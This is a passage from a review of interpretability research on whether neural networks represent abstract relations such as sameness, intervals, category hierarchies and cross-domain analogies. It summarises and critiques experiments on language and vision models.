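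If each token has only one role in training, a model can identify the pattern without comparing tokens. Suppose "lamp" appears in training only as an A and "river" only as a B. An example that ends in "lamp" must then be ABA. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained this way were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts but failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role in training.

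Longer training had a similar effect to more diverse data. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off, so the models first learned a statistical shortcut and only later relied on roles. A much smaller model, with two layers and half a million parameters, seemed to skip the shortcut. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was 96% when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model at the same stage. The researchers suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn the shortcut.

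Changing the architecture made little difference to flip rates. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might help with abstraction, including the separate queries, keys and values, but flip rates stayed between about 90% and 100%. Even a multilayer perceptron without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. The results were similar on another task, in which a model reads something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall".

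However, the small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama 3's three stages. They used what the researchers describe as a rotation in place of the other two, the induction and retrieval heads. At the end of the prompt, the activation holds both items of the unfinished example, each in its own set of directions. Over the following layers, the pattern determines which item moves into the directions that control the output. To check this, the researchers trained probes on ABA prompts and tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. In the first five layers, the probes tracked an item's role perfectly, and in the last five they tracked whether it was the right answer. Li and Webb suspect training on more patterns would produce the two missing stages, but they did not test this.

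### Ordered representations without a causal role

ABA and ABB depend only on which items are the same. Intervals between months are a richer relation, because many pairs of months have the same gap. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that said a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, which is "the same time as between May 13 and" another date. The model has to infer a gap of two months and apply it to May. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the numbers of the three months, the answer is

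$$D = C + (B - A) \pmod{12}$$

The model's top answer was right 62% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three 85% of the time.

To find out whether the activations represent the gap, the researchers had to separate it from the months themselves. They ran the model on every combination of three months and split each last-token activation, $\phi$, into parts:

$$\phi = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

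Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, $h_A$ is the effect of the first month on its own, and $h_{AB}$ is the joint effect of the first two months beyond their separate effects. For example, an activation might contain a number that is 1 when two objects have the same colour and 0 when they don't. If each object is equally often red or blue, this number averages 0.5 whether the first object is red or blue, and the same is true for the second, so neither object has an effect on its own. The whole effect is joint, at +0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch. A relation like "same colour" or "two months later" can therefore appear only in the joint parts.

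In the middle layers, the joint part for each pair of months varied mainly with the gap between them, so January–March and June–August had similar vectors. But the model used only $h_{AB}$. Removing it in layers 15–17 reduced accuracy sharply, while removing $h_{BC}$ or $h_{CA}$ at any layer had little effect. The model could have used $h_{CA}$ instead, by adding the gap between the first and third months to the second month. From about layer 18, the model relied on $h_{ABC}$, which by then varied with the answer. Removing $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 prevented this representation from forming.

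The model probably learned the unused order from its training text. In control prompts where the months merely appeared together, the joint parts for pairs were still ordered by the gap, whereas $h_{ABC}$ was ordered by the answer only when the prompt contained the task. A researcher who relied on similarity alone would have found three representations of an interval and could not have told which one the model used. The unused parts may even do some harm, since the model did better when the researchers kept only $\mu$ and $h_{ABC}$ in the later layers than when they left it unchanged.

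The representation of the gap also transfers between domains. When the researchers replaced $h_{AB}$ for January and March with $h_{AB}$ from a prompt about one o'clock and three o'clock, the model's accuracy on questions about months stayed about the same. Using an average vector for a different gap between hours shifted the answer by the corresponding number of months. This is good evidence that the model represents "two steps later" in a way that isn't specific to months. However, clock hours and months both form cycles of twelve, and people number months, so the model may represent the gap in both cases as the number two. The researchers report the same progression from $h_{AB}$ to $h_{ABC}$ in six other models, with weekdays and musical notes as well as months.

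### Same and different in images

People can easily tell whether two objects are the same, but image networks long seemed unable to learn this. Networks trained from scratch on pairs of abstract shapes typically memorized the training images. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this failure but found that some pretrained networks could succeed. The paper's best results came from a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It had been pretrained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with captions.

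After further training on pairs of squiggles, this network judged new squiggles with 99.6% accuracy. It also scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects, none of which were in that further training. These figures are medians of five runs, one of which generalised much less well. When the further training used photographs instead, the network scored 100% on new photographs but only 50% on squiggles, which is no better than guessing. It had probably learned to compare colours and textures, which black outlines don't have. As with the small language models, what a network learned about "same" depended on which shortcuts its training data allowed.

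A harder task, relational match-to-sample, requires a higher-order relation. In the version used in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024), an image contains two pairs of objects. The right answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" otherwise. The network has to work out whether each pair matches and then compare the two results, like the small four-input circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard described. Most animals and children under six have difficulty with this task.

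The CLIP network learned both tasks with at least 97% accuracy, and its attention patterns suggested that it worked in steps. In the first layers, patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked around the middle of the network, followed by attention between the two pairs. Lepori and colleagues call the first step the perceptual stage and the later steps the relational stage. Some networks, including one they trained from scratch to judge single pairs, did not show such a clear sequence.

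In the perceptual stage, the network stored colour and shape separately, so the researchers could change one without changing the other. To test how general the comparison was, they took an image of two objects that differed only in colour and gave both objects the same artificial colour vector. If the network can compare any two vectors, its answer should change to "same". This worked well when the artificial vector was the sum of two real ones and fairly well when it was a blend of them, but it failed when the vector was random. The network could therefore compare more than memorised objects, but only when the vectors resembled those of real colours and shapes.

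The researchers also used the match-to-sample task to look for representations of "same" and "different" themselves. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe could classify pairs as matching or non-matching almost perfectly. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the representation of a matching pair reliably made the network treat the pair as non-matching, but only at layer 5. At deeper layers, the probe could still classify the pairs, but changing the representation in this way had little effect. Adding the direction for "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect at any layer. In this network, "same" and "different" are therefore single directions that apply to pairs of many colours and shapes, and the network uses them in at least one layer.

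The two stages may also explain some failures. Networks that the researchers trained from scratch scored 50.1% on match-to-sample. Rewarding them during training for storing colour and shape separately raised this only to 54.4%, and rewarding them for attending first within objects and then between them did not raise it. With both rewards, the score was 94.1%, though only 77.4% on new combinations of shape and colour. A network that can't compare relations may therefore lack a suitable representation of the objects, a way of comparing them, or both.

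### Relation or object?

Psychologists also use a version of match-to-sample that has no right answer and shows which kind of similarity someone prefers. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave this test to vision-language models, which take both images and text. A prompt introduces an invented word, such as "XXX", with two sample images. One might show three circles (small, large, small) and the other three triangles in the same order of size. The model then chooses which of two further images is also an XXX.

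- The relational match has the same patterns of colour and size as the samples, but with a new shape and, where possible, new colours and sizes.
- The object match consists entirely of objects from the samples, but in a different pattern.

The patterns are the same kind as in the text experiments. For example, small–large–small is an ABA pattern. Five colour patterns and five size patterns give 25 combinations and 729 distinct trials. The relational rate is the share of trials in which a model picks the relational match. The researchers presented every trial in both orders, so a model that always picks the first image scores exactly 50%.

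| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.4% | 52.2% |
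| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| InternVL3 1B | 50.1% | 48.5% |
| InternVL3 2B | 49.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| InternVL3 38B | 100% | 98.8% |

Larger models generally chose the relational match more often. Minegishi and colleagues compare this to the "relational shift" in children, who first match objects and later come to prefer relations. The comparison fits Gemma 4 well, but it fits the smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3 models less well, because they scored about 50%, which suggests they had no preference. InternVL3 did not prefer objects until 8B, or relations until the largest size.

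The choice also depended on the images. InternVL3 14B picked the relational match 10% of the time when each image had two objects and 83% of the time when each had 20, perhaps because a long row makes the pattern more obvious. Models picked the relational match less often when colours and sizes were varied slightly at random, especially smaller models. Gemma 4 E4B's rate fell from about 75% to about 50%.

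A model could have chosen the relational match without recognising the pattern, by picking the image with only one shape. The samples and the relational match each contain a single shape, whereas the object match mixes shapes. When the researchers gave the object match a single shape too, the six models' rates of choosing the relational match changed by less than two percentage points. But a model that preferred one kind of relation did not necessarily prefer another. When the samples had only the number of objects in common, Gemma 4 26B chose the relational match 57% of the time, compared with 99.7% for patterns. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 100% to 82.5%.

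#### An object circuit and a relational circuit

Minegishi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether each layer represented the samples as more like the relational match or the object match. In Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, the samples were represented as more like the object match in early layers and more like the relational match in later ones. The switch came about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. The researchers describe this as two competing circuits, an early one for objects and a late one for relations, whose relative strength determines the answer. By "circuit" they mean layers and attention heads with a distinctive representation and a measurable effect, not a complete set of connections. Adding objects to the images strengthened the relational pattern inside most of the models they examined, as it did in the models'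 answers.

The smallest Qwen3.5 model doesn't fit this account well. Its activations favoured the object match at every layer, so it should have picked that match nearly every time, but it split its choices evenly. It may represent the objects without using them to choose. The single-shape shortcut could also affect the RSA results, because the researchers report a control for it only on the models' answers.

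To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched Gemma 4 26B between prompts in which the relational match was Image A and prompts in which it was Image B. A head in layer 28, near the end of the network, had the largest effect in favour of the relational match, and a head in layer 12 had the largest effect in favour of the object match. In five other models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network. Switching off the strongest relational head in Gemma 4 26B reduced the relational rate from 100% to 86.7%, and switching off the strongest three reduced it to 50%. Each of these tests used 60 judgements.

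The heads clearly matter for the choice, but they may not represent the relation. The two prompts in Minegishi and colleagues' patching test call for different letters, so a late head that carried only the answer "A" or "B" would get a high score, just as a head that represents "small–large–small" would. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts with the same right answer.

A test on ARC-AGI-1 provides some evidence that the heads matter for more than rows of circles and triangles. In this benchmark, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers switched off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma 4 26B and 31B. They scored the share of cells filled in correctly, because the intact 26B model got only about 23% of whole grids right. In both models, this lowered the score more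 than switching off three random heads did. But a head close to the output could be important for many tasks, including ones that don't involve relations, and random heads are a weak control for that. Comparing this drop with the drop on a task such as naming the colour of one cell would show whether the heads are especially important for relations.

#### Why step-by-step reasoning still works

When prompted to reason step by step, Gemma 4 26B still chose the relational match 100% of the time with its three strongest relational heads switched off. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that this reasoning uses a separate pathway that works through language, but they do not establish how.

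A likely explanation is that the model puts the relation into words. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.6 described both samples as "three identical shapes arranged in a row" before it looked for the same pattern in the other images. Once the description is written, later tokens can attend to it, and the model can compare descriptions one at a time. By the end, the text may already state which image matches, so the model only has to copy the letter. When it answers directly, it has to get from the images to a letter in a single pass. This explanation also works if the late heads only carry the decision, because the written conclusion would then replace them.

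If the model relies on its written description of the pattern, changing the description should change its answer. If someone edited "small, large, small" to "small, small, large" partway through the reasoning, the model should choose an image with the edited pattern. If it still chose the original pattern, the description would be a by-product and the model would be using some other representation of the relation. For an auditor, the result means that removing a relation from a model's direct answers does not remove it from answers the model reasons out in text.

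### Is "symbolic" the right word?

A computer program works the same way whichever number its variable $x$ holds. If a network's representations are symbols like $x$, they should have two properties. One is invariance, meaning that the representation of a role is the same whichever item fills the role. The other is indirection, meaning that the representation refers to an item without containing it, so the network has to look the item up.

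The evidence for invariance is good but incomplete. In Li and Webb's models, one vector could change the pattern for almost any words, and in Arora and colleagues' experiment, a gap between hours could replace a gap between months. However, the roles in Llama 3 70B retained traces of the words, and Lepori and colleagues' image network couldn't compare random vectors. Yang and colleagues accept that the model only approximates symbol processing. They point out that people also reason less reliably about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same, so perfect invariance may be too strict a standard.

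There is much less evidence for indirection, and the best of it comes from Llama 3 70B. When the researchers copied the role "same as the second item" into a new prompt, the model's answer shifted towards "door", the second item in that prompt. The copied activation came from a prompt where "fish" had that role, so the model must have looked up the item in the new prompt. The other experiments show this less clearly. Li and Webb's transformers already had both items at the final position and only had to select one. Arora and colleagues' model calculated an answer that wasn't in the prompt, which doesn't require looking anything up. A high flip rate shows only that a common vector controls which pattern the model follows, not that the model uses indirection. "Symbolic" is therefore a fair but approximate description of how Llama 3 70B handles ABA and ABB, while "abstract" would describe most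 of the other results better.

These mechanisms may not extend easily to the relation "causes". Attention is well suited to detecting sameness because it compares vectors, and identical words have similar vectors. A cause and its effect, such as rain and wetness, don't have to be alike. Yang and colleagues note that queries and keys could encode relations other than similarity, but their task needed only similarity. "Same" also applies in both directions, which may be why Li and Webb's models still learned it when queries and keys were identical. With identical queries and keys, "rain" matches "wet" exactly as strongly as "wet" matches "rain", so the match can't show which is the cause.

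## Are relations encoded in how concepts are arranged?

A network could represent relations by how it arranges the vectors for concepts. A map does this when it shows that Edinburgh is north of London by where the two dots lie, with no symbol for "north of". Similarly, the vectors for sparrow, bird and animal could be arranged systematically, with no vector for "is a kind of". Experiments that look for a matrix, a vector or an attention head that carries the relation could miss this. But any set of vectors has some arrangement, so it is also easy to see a meaningful one where there is none.

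### Kinds and subkinds

The best-known claim of this sort concerns categories and their subcategories. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the last step of a language model. This step takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A higher dot product makes the token more likely.

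Park and colleagues treat a category as the set of tokens that belong to it, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" if every mammal token is also an animal token. They then ask what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the odds of "dog" against "sparrow". If it did, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". From this requirement they prove that every animal token must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and that every other token must have a dot product of zero. A condition on hierarchies follows:

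$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

A dot product of zero means two vectors are perpendicular. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is therefore perpendicular to the animal vector, so making a concept more specific leaves its broader category unchanged.

Suppose the tokens dog, sparrow and daisy have the vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the vector for a category is the average of its members. Then animal is (1, 1, 0) and mammal, whose only member is dog, is (2, 0, 0). The step from animal to mammal is (1, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal because their dot product is zero. The step back is not perpendicular to mammal, because their dot product is −2. The arrangement therefore shows which concept is more general. Since the step to the more specific concept is perpendicular to the general one, the more specific concept always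 has the longer vector, by Pythagoras' theorem.

Park and colleagues tested the theory by estimating vectors for over 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. They took the concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and report that the geometry of the vectors matched WordNet's hierarchy. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), presenting the same work under the same title, list three further conditions, including that the step from mammal to bird should be perpendicular to the step from plant to animal. They also show that in Gemma 2B the cosine similarities between the concept vectors follow the distances between the concepts in WordNet.

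#### Made-up categories pass too

Suppose dog and daisy form a made-up category. The category's vector is (1, 0, 1), the step from there to dog is (1, 0, −1), and the two are perpendicular. The condition holds for this category just as it does for "animal", because the three token vectors are perpendicular to one another.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the evidence from real models has the same weakness. Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues "whiten" the token vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and every consistent hierarchy would pass. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, far fewer than its number of tokens, but random vectors in that many dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with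 a cosine similarity typically within about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$ of zero.

The article remade the published plots with emotion words, categories of random objects, and random vectors in place of the trained ones. All three versions looked much the same. "Joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park and colleagues replied that some contexts make both words more likely, so the two need not be opposites in this space.

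That reply applies to joy and sadness but not to the random categories. The match between cosine similarities and WordNet distances is better evidence than the right angles, and Choe and colleagues compare it with the pattern from shuffled vectors. But part of the match comes from how the vectors are made. The vector for "animal" comes from a set of tokens that includes the mammals, so it is bound to be similar to the vector for "mammal". In the three-token example, animal and mammal have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and so do the made-up category and dog.

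The method also covers only the output layer and single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to intermediate layers and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the fact that Babe Ruth is a baseball player.

#### A tree from word counts

Even if the arrangement is real, a network may not need a concept of "is a kind of" to produce it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur close together in text. They measure this with

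$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. The value is 0 if they meet only as often as chance would predict. On average, it fell roughly exponentially as the distance between the words in WordNet grew.

The word vectors learned by word2vec, an early method, depend on these co-occurrences. Nava and Wyart prove that if $M$ is positive and falls with distance, the main axes of the vectors split a regular tree from coarse to fine. In their example, a tree with "organism" at the root, the first axis gives every word the same sign, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

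The broad split comes first because its axis is stronger, meaning it has a larger eigenvalue. For birds against fish, the eigenvalue is the value of $M$ at distance 0 minus its value at distance 2, since the path from bird to fish goes through animal. The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to this tree, $f(d) = 1.967e^{-1.235d}$, gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The axis for plants against animals involves six words instead of two, and the same curve gives it an eigenvalue of about 2.71.

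Nava and Wyart found this pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B and also in word2vec, which has no attention heads and no layers for reasoning about kinds. They conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy. A language model could still use the arrangement, but finding it in the vectors does not show that the model represents the relation "is a kind of".

### Two domains with the same shape

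A hierarchy arranges concepts within one set, while an analogy connects two sets. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that two sets can correspond through the relations among their members, even if the members of one don't resemble the members of the other. They called this a second-order isomorphism. For example, they argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash.

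Two sets of vectors can match in this way even if they have no direction in common. Suppose the step from cold to warm water is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the step from warm to hot water is (0, 1, 0, 0), while the steps between the corresponding temperatures are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every water step is perpendicular to every temperature step. Yet in both domains the two steps are at right angles to each other, and their sum, the full step from cold to hot, is at 45° to each.

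In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for such matches in Gemma 2 2B. Their main example compares words for water with temperatures.

1. They made a steering vector for each concept by averaging the model's activations over texts that express it and subtracting the average over texts that don't. There were 18 water words, from "ice" to "steam", and 131 temperatures in degrees Celsius. The texts about water gave no temperatures in numbers, and the texts with temperatures had no water words.
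2. They subtracted vectors within each domain to get differences, which they call moves. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. There were 49 moves in each domain, all from colder to warmer.
3. In each domain, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every two moves. This gave one matrix for water and one for temperature. At this stage, they never compared a vector in one domain with a vector in the other.
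4. They measured how well the two matrices agreed with Spearman's rank correlation, as in RSA. With 49 moves, there are 1,176 pairs to rank.
5. They shuffled which word went with which temperature 5,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time.

At layer 10, the correlation was 0.62 for the real pairing. The shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and 95% of them were below 0.41. The real pairing also had a higher correlation than the shuffled ones at every other layer tested, and in two larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B.

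#### Why wrong pairings still correlate

Random pairings might be expected to average zero. They don't, because two moves that share an endpoint are alike whatever the words mean. Take three unrelated concepts with perpendicular vectors $x$, $y$ and $z$ of length 1. The moves from $x$ to $y$ and from $x$ to $z$ both subtract $x$, so

$$\cos(y - x,\; z - x) = \frac{(y-x)\cdot(z-x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{x \cdot x}{2} = 0.5$$

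Two moves with no endpoint in common would have a cosine similarity of 0. Shuffling changes which word goes with which temperature but not which moves share an endpoint, and that pattern is the same in both matrices. A wrong pairing would therefore produce about half of the 0.62. The evidence for a match is the gap between 0.62 and the shuffled results.

#### Shape without a common direction

Moves in the two domains were barely aligned, although they would point the same way if the model had a single direction for "warmer". The average cosine similarity between a water move and its Celsius counterpart was only 0.07, and it stayed below 0.09 at every layer. Moves within a domain were also only weakly aligned (0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius), perhaps because the concepts lie along a curve.

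Cowley and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for common features. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest features, and "steam" and 105 °C shared none either. Some matched pairs did share a feature, but it was a broad one common to a whole group of words. For example, ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet each shared a feature for winter weather and clothing with their temperatures. Overall, matched pairs overlapped barely more than unmatched ones (0.016 against 0.012, where 1 would mean identical sets).

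So the two domains match in shape much more than in direction, but it is less clear that the shape represents temperature. Shuffling the labels showed that the match depends on which words are paired with which numbers, but any two ordered scales might match this way. Water words from cold to hot might agree just as well with ages from 1 to 100, since both run from less to more, and Cowley and colleagues report no comparison with an unrelated scale. The correlation was already 0.56 at the earliest layer they tested, before the model had done much processing. This would fit an arrangement that comes mostly from word statistics, as in Nava and Wyart's account of hierarchy.

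Another weakness is that adding the temperature vectors to the model's activations often failed to make it mention the temperature, which such vectors are normally meant to do. The average score was between 0.19 and 0.50 out of 2, depending on the layer. This is a smaller concern because removing the weakest vectors did not change the result. Repeating the analysis in Fahrenheit gave the same correlation, but it adds little independent support because it used the same water vectors and nearly the same texts.

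### Metaphors and professions

Metaphors are a harder test than literal properties, such as the temperature of water, because an argument is not really a battle. Cowley and colleagues took three metaphors that the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made famous, and paired words from the two sides of each. They made every vector from texts that used the word literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault rather than a criticism.

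They also tested five professions (medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching), each with the same six roles. A doctor has a patient, a clinic and an illness to treat, just as a lawyer has a client, a law firm and a lawsuit. The table shows how often the real pairing did better than at least 95% of shuffled ones.

| Comparison | Sample pair | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
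| Importance is size | huge, important | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers |
| Argument is war | attack, criticise | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers |
| Ideas are food | digest, comprehend | 4 of 4 layers | 2 of 4 layers | 3 of 4 layers |
| Professions | doctor, lawyer | 2 of 10 pairs | 2–3 of 10 pairs | 2 of 10 pairs |

The result for war and argument is the most convincing because the two share no scale from less to more, and because the match in Gemma held at every layer when the researchers removed the 30% of word pairs with the weakest steering vectors. Importance and size match just as consistently, but both are ordered scales, so the objection about ages applies to them too.

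The match between ideas and food is fragile. One of its 12 pairs, "swallow" and "accept", had a steering vector that didn't work at layer 10, and without that pair the result at that layer was no longer significant. Cowley and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of pairs.

In all three metaphors, matching moves also pointed in slightly similar directions, so more than arrangement connects the two sides. Their cosine similarities were low, between 0.07 and 0.25, but still higher than for 95% of shuffled pairings. Comparing moves was still necessary, because comparing the concept vectors themselves revealed only the match for importance and size in Gemma.

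#### Why the professions failed

The professions come closest to Gentner's theory of analogy, in which two situations correspond because the same relations hold in both. In Gemma at layer 10, only medicine with dentistry and law with teaching passed, and dentistry is nearly a branch of medicine. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, but about 15% of shuffled pairings correlated at least as strongly.

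Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too alike for the test. A vector from one profession was almost as similar to vectors from another (0.70–0.78) as to vectors from its own (0.84–0.87), so other similarities may have obscured the roles. Six roles also allow only 15 moves per profession, so the test has little statistical power.

Comparing the differences between roles directly gives a more positive result. The differences in medicine had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with their counterparts in law, whereas 95% of shuffled pairings gave less than 0.20. All ten pairs of professions passed this simpler test. The step from doctor to patient therefore partly resembles the step from lawyer to client, much as a fixed offset would predict. For these roles, the model seems to encode some of the correspondence in common directions, which the test of arrangement was poorly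 suited to detect.

### What a matching shape leaves open

The researchers chose every pairing in advance, such as 10 °C with dew, 105 °C with steam, and "weapon" with "evidence". Their pairings fit better than randomly shuffled ones, but others might fit better still, and the researchers didn't have enough computing power to try them all. The method can therefore confirm an analogy that someone already has in mind, but it can't find new analogies or show that the model would draw the same one.

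No experiment changed the arrangement to see whether the model's answers changed. Cowley and colleagues suggest that similar shapes let a model compare distant domains through a simple map, and they cite one case in which attention heads align two distant curves before comparing them. But they say they have not shown that the model uses the matches they found. The experiment by Arora and colleagues on intervals between months is a reason for caution, because the model contained three orderly representations of an interval but used only one.

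To test whether the model uses the arrangement of these vectors, an experimenter could fit a simple map from the water vectors to the temperature vectors, leaving out "boiling water". They could then change the model's activation for "boiling water" so that the map sends it to 20 °C, and ask the model how hot the water is. If it still answered 100 °C, the map would describe the vectors but not how the model gets from water to temperature.

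A matching arrangement would also be limited as evidence that a model represents "causes". Suppose rain, fire and frost are arranged like wetness, smoke and ice. The rank correlation between the two sets is the same in either order, so we can't use it to tell which set contains the causes. Rain, fire and frost might also be arranged like umbrellas, extinguishers and scarves, which they don't cause in the same sense.

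### When features hide a relation

Cowley and colleagues had to name the structure they were looking for. A sparse autoencoder seems to avoid this, since it learns its dictionary from the activations alone. But it represents each activation as a sum of separate directions, which can hide how concepts combine.

Suppose a network's inputs are shapes of different colours. An autoencoder with a large enough dictionary may learn one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle", because training rewards it for using as few features as possible. This feature combines two concepts, although it looks like a basic unit because it responds to only one kind of thing.

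Roles make the problem worse. In a tensor product representation, which binds each item to its role, the similarity between rain as a cause and rain as an effect is

$$(f_{\text{rain}} \otimes r_{\text{cause}}) \cdot (f_{\text{rain}} \otimes r_{\text{effect}}) = (f_{\text{rain}} \cdot f_{\text{rain}})(r_{\text{cause}} \cdot r_{\text{effect}})$$

This is zero if the two role vectors are perpendicular. An autoencoder could then list the two as unrelated features, without showing that both are about rain. If the vectors for rain and fire are perpendicular too, "rain as a cause" and "fire as a cause" would also look unrelated, although they share the role that a search for "causes" is meant to find. The lack of common features between "boiling water" and 100 °C is therefore weak evidence that they have no component in common. The low cosine similarity between their moves is better evidence, though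 it too would miss a component bound in this way.

#### Autoencoders trained on autoencoders

One remedy is to look for structure in the dictionary itself. A meta-autoencoder is a second sparse autoencoder trained on the directions that the first one learned. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few more basic pieces. Researchers tried this on GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features in the first dictionary, 2,304 pieces in the second, and about four pieces per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, electricity and energy, space, and words that begin with a capital E.

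Replacing some of the pieces for Tokyo with pieces for Paris made GPT-2 favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but didn't change its country or continent. Other combinations didn't work. One edit that did move Tokyo to France relied on a piece for words ending in "-us", so it's doubtful that the labels describe what the pieces do. An ordinary autoencoder with a small dictionary found similar parts for Einstein, so the second level may not add much.

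A meta-autoencoder requires no hypothesis about which pieces make up a feature, but it still assumes that the feature is a sum of them. It can show that the Einstein feature involves Germany and physics, but not that Einstein was born in Germany and worked on physics. It therefore produces a finer list of concepts without the relations between them.

#### Probes with roles and fillers

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) builds roles into the probe. It uses the Othello network, which represents each square as empty or as holding "my" or "your" stone. Ordinary linear probes need a separate direction for each combination of the 64 squares and three states, or 192 in all. Those directions don't indicate when two of them concern the same square.

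The tensor-product probe instead learns a vector $r_s$ for each square (the role) and a vector $f_c$ for each state (the filler). It also learns a linear map that turns the activation into a grid of numbers, $B$. Its score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with only 58% as many parameters. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and states, accuracy fell to 85%, so redundancy among the 192 directions doesn't fully explain the result. They could also closely reconstruct the linear probes' directions from the parts of the new probe.

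The probe's training labels say which state each Othello square is in, but not which squares are next to each other. Yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that are adjacent on the board. Othello positions alone could produce some of this, because neighbouring squares often change together. To check, the researchers trained the same probe on real positions encoded with random vectors instead of the network's activations. Distances on the board then explained 24% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 54% for the real network. The arrangement of the square vectors partly encodes "next to", although the relation has no vector of its own here.

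Interventions don't settle whether the network uses the structure. Lee and colleagues changed the state of a square in the activations and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Changes made with the new probe led to almost no errors, but so did changes made with ordinary linear probes. This confirms that the information about the board affects the network's predictions, but it doesn't favour one description of that information over another. The researchers do not claim that the network itself combines squares and states by multiplication.

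They also acknowledge that researchers must know what roles and fillers to look for, which is easy on a board but hard in ordinary language. For "causes", the natural roles would be cause and effect, with rain, wetness, fire and smoke as fillers. A probe with these roles might fit sentences about the weather well just because researchers gave it the right labels. The evidence for a meta-concept would be better if the same two role vectors, without further training, also distinguished cause from effect in sentences about illnesses and machines.

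## Do language models represent that one thing causes another?

Language models process sentences that state a causal link, such as "The pipe burst, so the street flooded", and answer questions about which thing causes which. Researchers have traced how models handle connectives like "so", and have reported that models can represent the right answer to a causal question internally even when they answer it wrong. Neither finding is good evidence yet that a model represents the relation "causes" itself.

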